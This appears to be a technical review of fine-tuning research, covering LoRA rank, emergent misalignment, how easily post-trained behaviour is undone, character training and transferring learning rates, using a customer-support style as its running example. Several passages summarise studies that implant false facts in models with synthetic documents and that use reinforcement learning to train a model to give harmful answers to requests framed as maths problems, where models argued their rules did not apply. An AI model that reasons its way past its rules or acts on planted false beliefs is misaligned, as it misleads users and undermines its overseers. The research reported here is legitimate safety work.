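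Model size clearly matters within the Qwen2.5 family, but it doesn't give a general threshold. Mistral 7B passed 6% in several of the runs by Nghiem and colleagues on insecure code and on data with a small share of harmful requests. Drake and Eberstadt found that the larger Gemma 2 27B wrote about twice as much insecure code after training but showed only a borderline rise in misalignment, from 0.5% to 1.7%. They also acknowledge that other researchers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by full fine-tuning on insecure code, a combination that had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 32B. They suggest that this task lies closer to broad misalignment for GPT-4o. That could be true, but it can't be tested yet because they have no way to measure the distance in GPT-4o.

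The choice of adapted layers could have contributed to the rising trend. Attention-only adapters tend to learn less well, and adapting only two attention matrices restricts them further, so extra rank may help them more than it would help an adapter that covers all layers. This can't explain the falling trend at 32 billion parameters, because better learning there went with less misalignment.

Scaling explains the rising trend less well than the falling one. Nghiem and colleagues describe the settings as the same at every rank, which suggests that α stayed at 64. With the multiplier α/r, adapters of different ranks should then initially learn at about the same speed. If α instead rose with rank, the higher ranks would have taken larger steps, which would explain part of the rise.

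The effect of rank is hard to isolate from existing experiments. For example, *An Emergent Mirage* produced misalignment in the same 14-billion-parameter chat model with a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. But the two setups also differed in α (256 and 64), learning rate (0.00002 and 0.00001) and how many layers they adapted, so any difference in their results could come from rank or any of these other three settings.

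Nadaf compares the persona-subspace results with those of Drake and Eberstadt and sees no contradiction. But Nadaf didn't compare different ranks, or LoRA with full fine-tuning, and so can't settle the question of rank. Nadaf also cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently across seeds. Because the effect varies so much between models, a trend in one model at one seed is weak evidence for a general rule about rank.

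Drake and Eberstadt did not run LoRA on medical advice, and Nghiem and colleagues report no full fine-tuning on insecure code, so neither study can show whether changing the data alone reverses the trend. The most useful experiment would train the same model on each kind of data, at several LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning, tuning the learning rate for each run.

Until someone does this, the software company has no reason to raise or lower the rank as a safeguard against broad changes. The support replies it trains on are harmless, but they could still strengthen a general trait, such as impatience with customers, that makes terse answers more likely. The engineers can check for this by asking the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to support, in more than one prompt format. When Drake and Eberstadt switched from the plain training format to the model's normal chat format, measured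 misalignment fell from 4.8% to 2.1% with the same weights.

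## Replacing behaviour that post-training put there

To replace the greetings that the software company's chat model learned in post-training, fine-tuning has to produce terse replies both to tickets like the 5,000 examples and to kinds of support request the examples never covered. The replies should stay terse when a customer's messages invite the old style, and the greetings should not return after later training on something else. A model can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others.

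### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that post-trained behaviour is easy to dislodge because pretraining used so much more data, an effect they call elasticity. They treat the model as a compressor with limited room that must encode one pool of pretraining text, post-training examples and a little new fine-tuning data. It does best overall by giving short codes to the pool's common patterns, most of which come from pretraining.

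Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining and post-training data. Let l be the amount of new data as a fraction of the post-training data, and let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the post-training data. As new data arrives, both measures get worse, and

dγ₂/dl ≈ k · dγ₁/dl,

up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data, the fit to the post-training data gets worse roughly 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less.

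If this is right, the company should find the greetings easy to remove. But the terse style would come from even less data than the greetings did, so it would be just as easy to lose.

The proof assumes that the model learns from the whole pool at once, but real training uses the datasets in order, and the order matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI at different stages of training, and reports that documents added near the end changed the pretrained-only model's behaviour more than documents spread throughout. Under the theorem, the model also gets worse on the pretraining data, though more slowly than on the post-training data, so losing post-trained behaviour quickly does not mean returning to pretrained behaviour.

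### Does a lower loss show a pull?

Ji and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they looked for "resistance", a tendency of pretrained models to keep their original distribution. They took Llama 2 and Llama 3 models that had only been pretrained, fine-tuned them for one epoch, and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected each checkpoint's answers to held-out prompts, then trained an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers (the forward direction) and the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers (the backward direction).

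Training from a later checkpoint back to an earlier one gave a lower training loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. The gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. For Llama 2 7B on a general instruction dataset, the loss was 0.159 going back from the second checkpoint to the first and 0.202 going forward.

This result doesn't establish a pull towards pretraining, because each direction trains on different target answers. The loss is the entropy of the target answers plus the KL divergence between those answers and the model's predictions. Suppose the earlier checkpoint's answers have an entropy of 0.15 nats per token, the later one's have 0.19, and training reduces the divergence to 0.01 in both directions. The losses are then 0.16 and 0.20, even though neither target was harder to reach.

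Going back may also be easier because the later checkpoint has already trained on everything that shaped the earlier one's answers, while the earlier checkpoint hasn't trained on the data behind the later one's. Researchers could test this by subtracting each target's entropy and then repeating the experiment on a chat model as they train it towards raw web text. If going back to the chat model were also easier, the effect would not depend on pretraining.

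### Rebound

The second kind of experiment tested for "rebound", in which a model that has moved further from pretraining returns faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers. The models with the most positive or safe training scored highest at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended up below the others. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in versions of the small open model TinyLlama that had trained on more text.

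A model that starts higher has further to fall, but that alone does not explain why it ends up below a model that started lower. The TinyLlama result is the only direct test of the effect of the amount of pretraining data. It has another possible explanation, which is that a model pretrained on more text may learn anything faster from a few examples, including how to write a bad review.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without any reference to pretraining. They derive how one step of SFT changes the probability of a desired kind of answer. Part of the change comes from the new data. The rest, in the simplest version of their formula, is

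−p₊ · Σ qᵢ² + p₋ · Σ sⱼ²,

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the desired and undesired kinds of answer, and qᵢ and sⱼ are the probabilities of particular tokens within each kind. The sum of squares is 1 if the model always uses the same token and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. For a model that behaves as desired 95% of the time, the first term is therefore −0.95 if its wording never varies and about −0.1 if it has ten equally likely wordings.

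By this account, rebound works in both directions, so a thoroughly misaligned model is also easy to realign. Narrow training data strengthens the effect, which could explain the overtaking if more positive examples made the models' outputs more uniform. Huang and colleagues found reversals in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and sentiment, and their results with more and less varied data matched the formula. The company's replies are uniform by design, so varying their wording within the house style might make the new behaviour last longer.

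Huang and colleagues also found that after later training had mostly removed a behaviour, models relearned it faster than they had first learned it. A greeting rate of zero therefore doesn't show that the old behaviour is gone from the weights, and a few old-style replies in next month's training data could bring it back.

### Evidence of movement towards the pretrained model

Whatever the cause, fine-tuned chat models often become more like their pretrained versions. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen from a set of 15,000 by the size of the gradient each one produced. The gradient is large when the model's own answer would differ sharply from the example. In the table, attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with.

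| Model | Examples | KL from pretrained model | KL from chat model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| | Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| | Moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Before fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against Qwen and 3.2% against Llama. Fine-tuning on the examples with large gradients left both models least safe and closest to their pretrained versions.

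Bach and colleagues interpret this as elasticity, but they also found that the examples with large gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, where a wordy chat model had to learn to answer briefly. Short, plain answers may be closer to what the pretrained model would write. If so, the content of the data would explain the movement without any pull towards the pretrained weights. Their more direct test compared the examples' gradients with the direction from the chat model's weights back to the pretrained ones. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the cosine was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for moderate ones, and in the middle layers there was no difference.

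They recommend leaving out the examples with large gradients. The company can't easily do that, because those are likely to be the examples that teach the terse style.

Drake and Eberstadt measured the movement in activations. They defined an alignment axis as the difference between the pretrained-only and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B, pointing towards the chat version, and compared it with the drift of four fine-tuned versions of the chat model. All four moved back towards the pretrained model, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80, whether they were trained on secure or insecure code, with LoRA or full fine-tuning. The axis accounted for between 56% and 64% of the squared length of the drift.

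The fully fine-tuned models moved as far along the alignment axis, relative to their total drift, as the LoRA models, but almost none of their answers were misaligned, so this movement did not cause the misalignment in some of these models. The axis was also nearly at right angles to the persona direction from the previous section.

The prompt format could explain much of the result. All four runs used a plain-text template without the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, so that the pretrained-only and chat models would get the same treatment. Teaching a chat model to answer plain text may make it less like a chat model, whatever the answers contain, which would produce the same cosine for every dataset and method. Training the model on its own ordinary answers in the plain template could test this. If the cosine were still near −0.75, the template would be the cause.

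The cosine also needs careful interpretation because both differences share the chat model as an endpoint. If the three models were equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5, even though the fine-tuned model would be no nearer to the pretrained model than the chat model was. At −0.75, the fine-tuned model is nearer unless its distance from the chat model is more than 1.5 times the distance between the chat and pretrained models.

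Padmanabhan and colleagues found that benchmark scores fell most where post-training had raised them most, which is further evidence that fine-tuning tends to undo post-training. The evidence that the volume of pretraining data causes this is much weaker.

### Implanting false facts in chat models

Researchers have also tried to replace what a chat model has already learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents (about 20 million tokens), such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented it as true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a rank-64 adapter on the mix for one epoch.

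Their tests of depth are a good example for the company to follow. They gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven after it had learned that cakes bake at 450°F. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another test, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Finally, they checked whether classifiers trained on the original model's activations classified the fact as true.

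Most of the implanted facts passed the tests. When a fact was stated in a system prompt instead, the model used it well on the indirect tasks but often abandoned it under pressure, so good behaviour on untrained prompts doesn't guarantee that a change will last. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were the weakest. A model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the starting model assigned to a false fact predicted how well the fact could be implanted, with an R² near 0.6 on most tests.

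Slocum and colleagues varied several of the settings that matter here:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 instead of 64, one epoch | Much weaker belief |
| Rank 1, ten epochs | Strong belief again |
| 500 to 40,000 documents | Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 |
| 2,000 documents repeated, same number of steps as 40,000 | Little loss for plausible facts; for one implausible fact, belief fell from 80% to 50% |
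| More varied documents, same number | Little change on direct questions, large gains on indirect ones |

The rank-1 result is the most useful for diagnosing failures. Training for ten epochs showed that rank 1 had enough capacity to change the model's behaviour. An engineer who stopped after one epoch might have decided that the rank was too small. The experiments didn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

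*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a smaller recipe that trains a rank-32 adapter for one epoch on 1,000 documents, or two million tokens. It reports that the exact settings matter little if tokens per fact and total weight movement stay the same. This agrees with the rank-1 result, but it summarises experience rather than a sweep of settings. The check also tested whether the model could recall the fact, which is easier than holding to it in an argument.

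Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for each false fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a tagged part of the prompt, so that the model would accept any new fact placed there. On simple questions about unseen facts, the model treated the fact as its own knowledge in 9% of answers before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. They also trained 25 separate models on one fact each, using 10,000 documents and one epoch. When a user pushed back, these models held to their facts better than the model trained on many facts.

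### Training a new character

Giving a chat model a new character is closer to the company's task, because it replaces a manner of speaking. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic and caring ones. They first used preference optimisation, with in-character answers preferred over the model's ordinary ones. Then they had the model write 12,000 transcripts in which it described itself or talked to itself in character, and trained it on these for one epoch. Both stages used rank-64 LoRA.

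One test told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. The trained characters survived this better on average than characters set by a system prompt. In another test, the original chat model wrote the first reply, and the fine-tuned model had to continue after the user said "Tell me more". A classifier then tried to recognise the character from the continuation. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recognition, was:

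| Model | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

After the first stage, some models went back to their old style when it appeared earlier in the conversation. They did so much less after the second stage. The second stage also added more training, so the self-descriptions may not explain all of the improvement. Maiya and colleagues didn't vary the rank or the number of epochs, or try full fine-tuning. The company can copy the test by starting a conversation with a long, friendly reply from the original model and counting how often the next reply is terse.

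In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether a character survives further training, which none of the work above does. They used rank-32 LoRA to teach gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, five rules through synthetic documents, SFT and 60 steps of reinforcement learning. They then used more reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking the rule against causing harm, but only when a harmful request was written as a mathematics problem.

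After 60 steps of the new training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the models with character training to 60%. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. A model whose character training had left out the rule against harm resisted about as much at first, so the delay did not come from that rule. Some effects of character training lasted, including reasoning about the rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with character training first argued that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

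Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a similar split after updating every weight. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which had only been pretrained, on 190 million tokens about a charter for choosing ships fairly, then instruction-tuned it. Next, they used LoRA to teach it the task with 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit over the charter cut this to 13%, but the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before.

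A few later examples changed the behaviour, even though it came from full-weight training on far more data. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because those examples showed the exact kind of decision that the test measured. Still, the company shouldn't rely on asking the model how it writes to customers.

### Does a higher rank spread the new behaviour further?

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide the widest comparison of settings. They trained five chat models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared on others. They varied the LoRA rank, the number of epochs, the amount of data and the learning rate, and included full fine-tuning. The two rates followed

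Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a is −0.5 and b is 0.8. A model that shows the behaviour 50% of the time on the trained subject will then show it 31% of the time on the other one, and a model at 84% will show it 62% of the time.

For Qwen2.5 14B, the slope b for unsafe answers differed by at most 0.13 between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Rank, learning rate and training length affected the spread mainly by changing how well the model learned the trained behaviour. The choice of which layers to train had a larger effect. Unsafe answers spread less when only the last three layers were trained than when only the first three were, although flattery spread almost completely in both cases.

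This helps to explain why misalignment rose with rank in the previous section's experiments on harmful advice, where higher ranks probably learned the advice better. Mukherjee and colleagues did not use insecure code, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies there. The fit was also less exact for some models than the pooled results suggest. When the researchers predicted the unsafe rates of a model left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.67.

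### Diagnosing a failed override

Suppose the company trains a rank-16 adapter for one epoch and 30% of replies still open with a greeting. That result alone doesn't show that the rank was too low, because the learning rate may have been too low, the run too short, or the examples too few or too similar.

The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) shows that these explanations are easy to confuse. Its developers trained Qwen3-8B to play fictional characters and found that LoRA learned the format of the dialogue but little about the characters' worlds. They attributed this to the low rank and switched to full fine-tuning. But LoRA learned more about those worlds at a higher learning rate, so weak training caused at least part of the failure. The adapter then overfitted, possibly because the data had too little variety. By comparison, Slocum and colleagues needed thousands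 of documents to implant a single fact.

The engineers should first check whether the greetings persist on the training prompts, then on new tickets, and then under pressure. To separate the causes, they could compare rank 16, rank 256 and full fine-tuning, adapting the same layers and using the model's normal chat template throughout. Each method needs its own sweep of, say, four learning rates, with separate runs of one and four epochs. The engineers should repeat the comparison on a second set of 5,000 replies that covers more kinds of request in more varied wording. That makes 48 runs, plus a few repeats of the best ones with new random seeds.

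| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Greetings persist on training prompts, but more steps or a higher learning rate at rank 16 removes them | Too little training |
| They persist at rank 16 at every learning rate and length, but disappear at rank 256 | Too little capacity, or a difficulty in training low-rank adapters |
| They disappear on training prompts but persist on new kinds of ticket at every rank, and the varied data removes them | Narrow data |
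| They return only when the conversation already contains a chatty reply | No training examples with the old style in context |
| They return after later training on unrelated data | The old habit was suppressed, not removed |

A held-out set of tickets can't test the last two rows. To test whether the greetings return, the engineers can fine-tune the finished model briefly on unrelated data and count the greetings again. They can also add 50 old-style replies and compare how fast the greetings come back with how fast a pretrained-only model learns them from the same examples.

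If the budget doesn't cover 48 runs, the engineers should first try training longer at rank 16, since ten epochs were enough to make even rank 1 work in the experiment on false facts. They should monitor the model's other abilities as they do this. If greetings persist only on new kinds of ticket, they should change the training examples before they change the rank.

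## When a recipe must be retuned for another base model

The 48 runs in the previous section would give the software company a recipe for one chat model. When a better model comes out, the company will want to train it in the same house style, and repeating all 48 runs would be expensive. How many it can skip depends on which results have to carry over. Settings that minimise validation loss on one model may well do the same on the next. The settings that removed the greetings without affecting the model's other abilities are less certain to work again.

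### Two laws for the best learning rate

Thinking Machines swept the learning rate on 14 Llama and Qwen models, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and fitted a formula that predicts the best rate from a model's width. Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, a guide for users of its training service, gives the formula as

η = 0.00005 · M · (2000/H)ᵖ,

where H is the width, meaning how many activations each layer passes to the next for one token. M is 1 for full fine-tuning and 10 for LoRA (the original fit gave 9.8). The exponent p is 0.0775 for Qwen and 0.781 for Llama, so doubling the width lowers the best rate by 5% in one family and by 42% in the other. Rank does not appear in the formula, which agrees with what Maximal-Update Adaptation predicts when the multiplier is α/r. According to the guide, using the formula instead of a full sweep raises the loss by less than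 0.5%.

O'Neill and colleagues fitted a formula of the same form to their nine models and found that the best LoRA learning rate was 0.001 at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, in both families. The best rate for full fine-tuning was near 0.00003, about 33 times smaller. When they chose rates for one family using the formula fitted to the other, the loss was within 0.004 nats of the loss with the family's own formula. Using 0.001 for every LoRA run raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each one.

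For two models of the same width, the recommendations are:

| Model | Full fine-tuning, Thinking Machines | Full fine-tuning, O'Neill and colleagues | LoRA, Thinking Machines | LoRA, O'Neill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000029 | 0.00003 | 0.00029 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.000047 | 0.00003 | 0.00047 | 0.001 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the two studies agree almost exactly on the learning rate for full fine-tuning, but O'Neill and colleagues needed a LoRA rate 3.5 times as high as the other study's. The adapter's scaling doesn't explain the difference, because both studies used α/r with α = 32.

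### Why one ratio is 10 and the other is 33

Part of the gap may come from rounding. O'Neill and colleagues tried learning rates about a factor of three apart, so their ratio could only come out as 10, 33 or 100. A true ratio of 20 would have appeared as 10 or 33. They describe the ratio as loosely identified and recommend carrying over the learning rate itself, not the ratio.

The schedule probably matters more. Thinking Machines kept the learning rate constant, while O'Neill and colleagues used a cosine schedule. A cosine run that peaks at 0.001 has about the same total learning rate as a constant run at 0.0005, which is close to the 0.00047 that the Thinking Machines formula gives for Qwen3-8B. O'Neill and colleagues also trained that model with a constant rate on two datasets. The constant schedule was 0.002 nats better than the cosine schedule at 0.0003 and 0.045 nats worse at 0.001.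 The lower constant rate was therefore better than the higher one, unless the cosine runs were at least 0.047 nats worse at 0.0003 than at 0.001.

This explains the LoRA learning rates better than it explains the ratio, because the schedule should shift the best learning rate for full fine-tuning too. It also leaves a factor of nearly two unexplained for Llama-3.1-8B.

The length of the run has some effect. Thinking Machines suggests a higher ratio of about 15 for short runs, such as the 78 steps that 5,000 examples take at a batch size of 64. But in the customer-data sweeps, the best LoRA learning rate hardly changed between batch sizes of 64 and 8, even though the smaller batch size takes 625 steps.

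The data can also change the ratio of LoRA's best learning rate to that of full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues found that datasets with more tokens per example favoured higher rates. Across their four datasets, the best rate rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 for full fine-tuning but only 1.3 to 1.4 for LoRA, so the ratio was smaller where the examples were longer.

Thinking Machines reasoned that the ratio of the best LoRA learning rate to the best full fine-tuning rate should be H/(2α), where H is the model's width, if LoRA's best rate doesn't depend on rank and LoRA at full rank behaves like full fine-tuning. With α = 32, that gives 32 for a width of 2,048 and 64 for a width of 4,096. Neither study found a ratio that grew with width like this, and Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has no adequate explanation for the value of 10. An early version of its *LoRA Primer* recommended a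 LoRA rate 20 to 100 times the full fine-tuning rate, depending on model size, which is about what H/(2α) predicts for models of ordinary width. The later version recommends about 10 times the full fine-tuning rate.

Multiplying a new model's best full fine-tuning learning rate by 10 or by 33 isn't enough to choose its LoRA learning rate. Two LoRA runs, at learning rates of 0.0003 and 0.001, cover most of the range where the estimates disagree.

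### Mixtures of experts and much larger models

O'Neill and colleagues tested their rule on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters that they had not used to fit the rule. Across four datasets and four batch sizes, 0.001 was the best LoRA learning rate in 13 of 16 cases. Using that rate in all 16 raised the loss by an average of 0.0011 nats over the best rate for each case, compared with 0.0026 on the ordinary models. Full fine-tuning worked best at 0.00003 in six of eight cases, close to the predicted 0.000038.

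The same LoRA settings were then applied, without any sweep, to Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models with 80 and 235 billion parameters. The 80-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss than the tuned 30-billion-parameter model on three of the four datasets, and the 235-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss than the 80-billion-parameter model, also on three of the four.

These last results are encouraging but weaker than they look. A larger model would probably reach a lower loss even with a somewhat wrong learning rate, and without a sweep we can't calculate the regret. All three mixtures come from the Qwen3 family. The full sweep on the 30-billion-parameter model is better evidence that the rule carries over to a new architecture.

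Changing the method can shift the best learning rate more than changing the model does. In the same study, the best rate for the Muon optimiser was about a third of the best rate for AdamW, a common version of Adam, and Muon's loss rose quickly at rates above its best. *Learning Rate Matters* compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants and found that they worked best in different ranges of learning rate, although their peak scores were within 1 to 2% of one another once tuned. If the company changes the optimiser or the type of adapter along with the model, it should treat the old learning rate as a guess.

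### Too high is worse than too low

All 38 runs that failed to improve on the untrained model used a LoRA learning rate of 0.003, the highest in the customer-data sweeps and three times the recommended value. They included all 16 runs of Llama-3.1-8B at that rate. Another 24 LoRA runs improved on the untrained model but ended well above their lowest loss. These also used a rate of 0.003, and most were runs of Llama-3.2-3B or of Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters.

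O'Neill and colleagues attribute the failures to larger models having lower best learning rates. This explanation seems to conflict with their finding that the best rate is flat across model sizes, though they could have missed a slow decline because the rates they tested were a factor of three apart. The explanation fits better with the Thinking Machines formula, which gives Llama-3.1-8B one of the lower rates.

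Whatever the cause, a learning rate three times too low for a given model usually raises the loss by a few hundredths of a nat or less, whereas one three times too high can ruin the run. A constant schedule makes the failure worse. At a constant rate of 0.003, runs on Qwen3-8B finished 1.7 to 5.0 nats above their best checkpoint. When the company moves to a model with no published learning-rate sweep, it should start below 0.001 and increase the rate from there.

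### A good loss on one model and a good reply from another

Engineers can use validation loss to choose among runs of the same model, but not to compare a new model with the old one, because different models split text into tokens differently. In the customer data, the average support answer was 129 tokens for Llama and 167 for Qwen3. If both models gave the whole answer the same probability, Llama's loss per token would be 29% higher.

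O'Neill and colleagues also had a model grade replies from all nine models before any fine-tuning. Within each family, models with a lower loss generally got higher grades. But on some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen3 models of similar size and still got lower grades. Tokenisation can't explain this, since it would raise Llama's loss or leave it about the same. With three Llama models, the pattern within that family is only indicative, but the comparison between families is enough to show that the company shouldn't choose between two of them by loss.

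A learning rate can also be right for the loss and still leave the old behaviour in place. Say the recipe took the old chat model from greeting 99% of customers to greeting 1%. It divided the odds of a greeting by 99 × 99, or 9,801. If the new model starts by greeting 99.9% of customers, its odds are 999 to 1, and the same division leaves

999/9,801 ≈ 0.10,

or a greeting in about 9% of replies. As in the earlier examples, the average loss would barely register the difference. The calculation overstates the problem somewhat, because training pushes harder where a model is more wrong. It still shows why the company has to count greetings again on the new model, both before and after fine-tuning.

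### Preference optimisation: the best setting becomes the worst

The most direct test of whether settings carry over to another base model, judged by behaviour, used a different training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. A constant, β, controls the balance between fitting the pairs and staying close to the reference.

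In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all of which had first gone through the same SFT. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and β on every model, and more on some, then scored the results on four chat evaluations and seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following.

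At 4 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst settings was about 295 Elo points, so the best model would win about 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons with the worst. By comparison, DPO improved on SFT by 176 points in total. The worst settings left the model with a lower rating than it started with.

On the chat evaluations, the nine settings ranked similarly on the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, with a correlation of 0.70. Rankings were also similar among the three larger models, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.82. Every correlation between a small model and a larger one was negative, from −0.72 to −0.13, so settings that worked well on the small models tended to work poorly on the larger ones.

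With only nine settings, a correlation has to be near 0.7 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so most of the six negative values mean little individually. The ranking for the smallest model is also doubtful because the two judge models disagreed about it (−0.27), though they agreed closely on the other four sizes. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gives a more reliable comparison. Its best setting by overall score was the worst of the nine at 4 billion parameters, a regret of 1.00 on a scale from 0 for the best setting to 1 for the worst.

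Partial runs on the target model predicted the final ranking of settings much better. After 600 of about 2,000 steps, the ranking correlated with the final one at 0.90 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 0.85 for the 4-billion model and 0.63 for the 14-billion model. At 4 billion, the setting that led at step 600 also had the best final result. This test slightly favors partial runs, because each partial result came from the same run as the final one and shared its random seed. Each setting was run with only one seed.

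Changing the data could hurt a recipe's performance as much as changing the model. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine settings with a second set of preference pairs. The setting that worked best on the first dataset was also the best on the second at 0.6 billion parameters, but it was the worst at 8 and 14 billion. The larger models may have done better with a higher learning rate on the second dataset partly because those runs lasted 469 steps instead of about 2,000.

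How far this applies to SFT is uncertain. SFT has no β and no reference model in its objective, and Mahadik and colleagues did not vary LoRA rank and used a different measure. In DPO, choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat evaluations, worse than the middle of the scale. But in the customer-data study, loss predicted grades fairly well within each model, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A learning rate that carries over for loss is therefore likely to carry over for answer quality on the trained task, though not necessarily for how far a style spreads or what the model forgets. The effects of rank on behaviour may not carry over either, since misalignment after training on insecure code fell as rank increased in Qwen2.5 32B but not in the 14B version.

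### Models that are harder to fine-tune because of their pretraining

The learning-rate formulas account for a model's width and family but not for how its developer pretrained it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model, on the same conversations, tuning the learning rate for each checkpoint. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. On several tests, it was no better after fine-tuning than the checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

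They call this catastrophic overtraining. It did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models with up to 3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues' explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. To test this without fine-tuning, they trained small models (15 to 90 million parameters) on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more pretraining a model had received, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, but beyond some point its sensitivity grows faster.

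A simplified mathematical model shows why. It is a two-layer linear network of width d, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If noise of size γ disturbs both layers, learning the nth feature, with strength σₙ, changes the loss of the disturbed network by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, the term 2dγ² equals 2. Any feature weaker than 2 then adds more loss through the noise than it removes by improving the predictions, so further training makes the disturbed network worse.

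The effect of further pretraining on fine-tuning depends on how the best learning rate for the new task changes. If it falls sharply, the lower rate offsets the model's greater sensitivity, and both new and old abilities can keep improving. If it falls only slowly, the new task may improve while old abilities get worse. If it doesn't fall at all, both eventually get worse. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best rate was flat across model sizes, but they did not compare checkpoints from one pretraining run, so their result doesn't show which case applies to current models.

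### Is the learning-rate decay to blame?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, accept the effect but attribute much of it to the way developers lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining. Their argument rests on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves around the model's weights. For a single weight x with loss ½sx², where s is the sharpness, each step of gradient descent at rate η multiplies x by

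1 − ηs.

If the learning rate η times the sharpness s is more than 2, every step overshoots by more than the one before. Training can therefore settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η, and lowering η allows the model to move into sharper regions. Nobody has proved that large language models follow this rule exactly. But SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B were both trained at a constant learning rate that was lowered at the end, and in both models sharpness stayed level until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. For SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point.

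The timing is suggestive, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Developers often change the pretraining data in the final phase as well, which could have similar effects. Decay is also unlikely to be the whole story, because the small models in the noise experiment all finished with a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive with more tokens. (A longer run does spend more steps at low rates, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely.)

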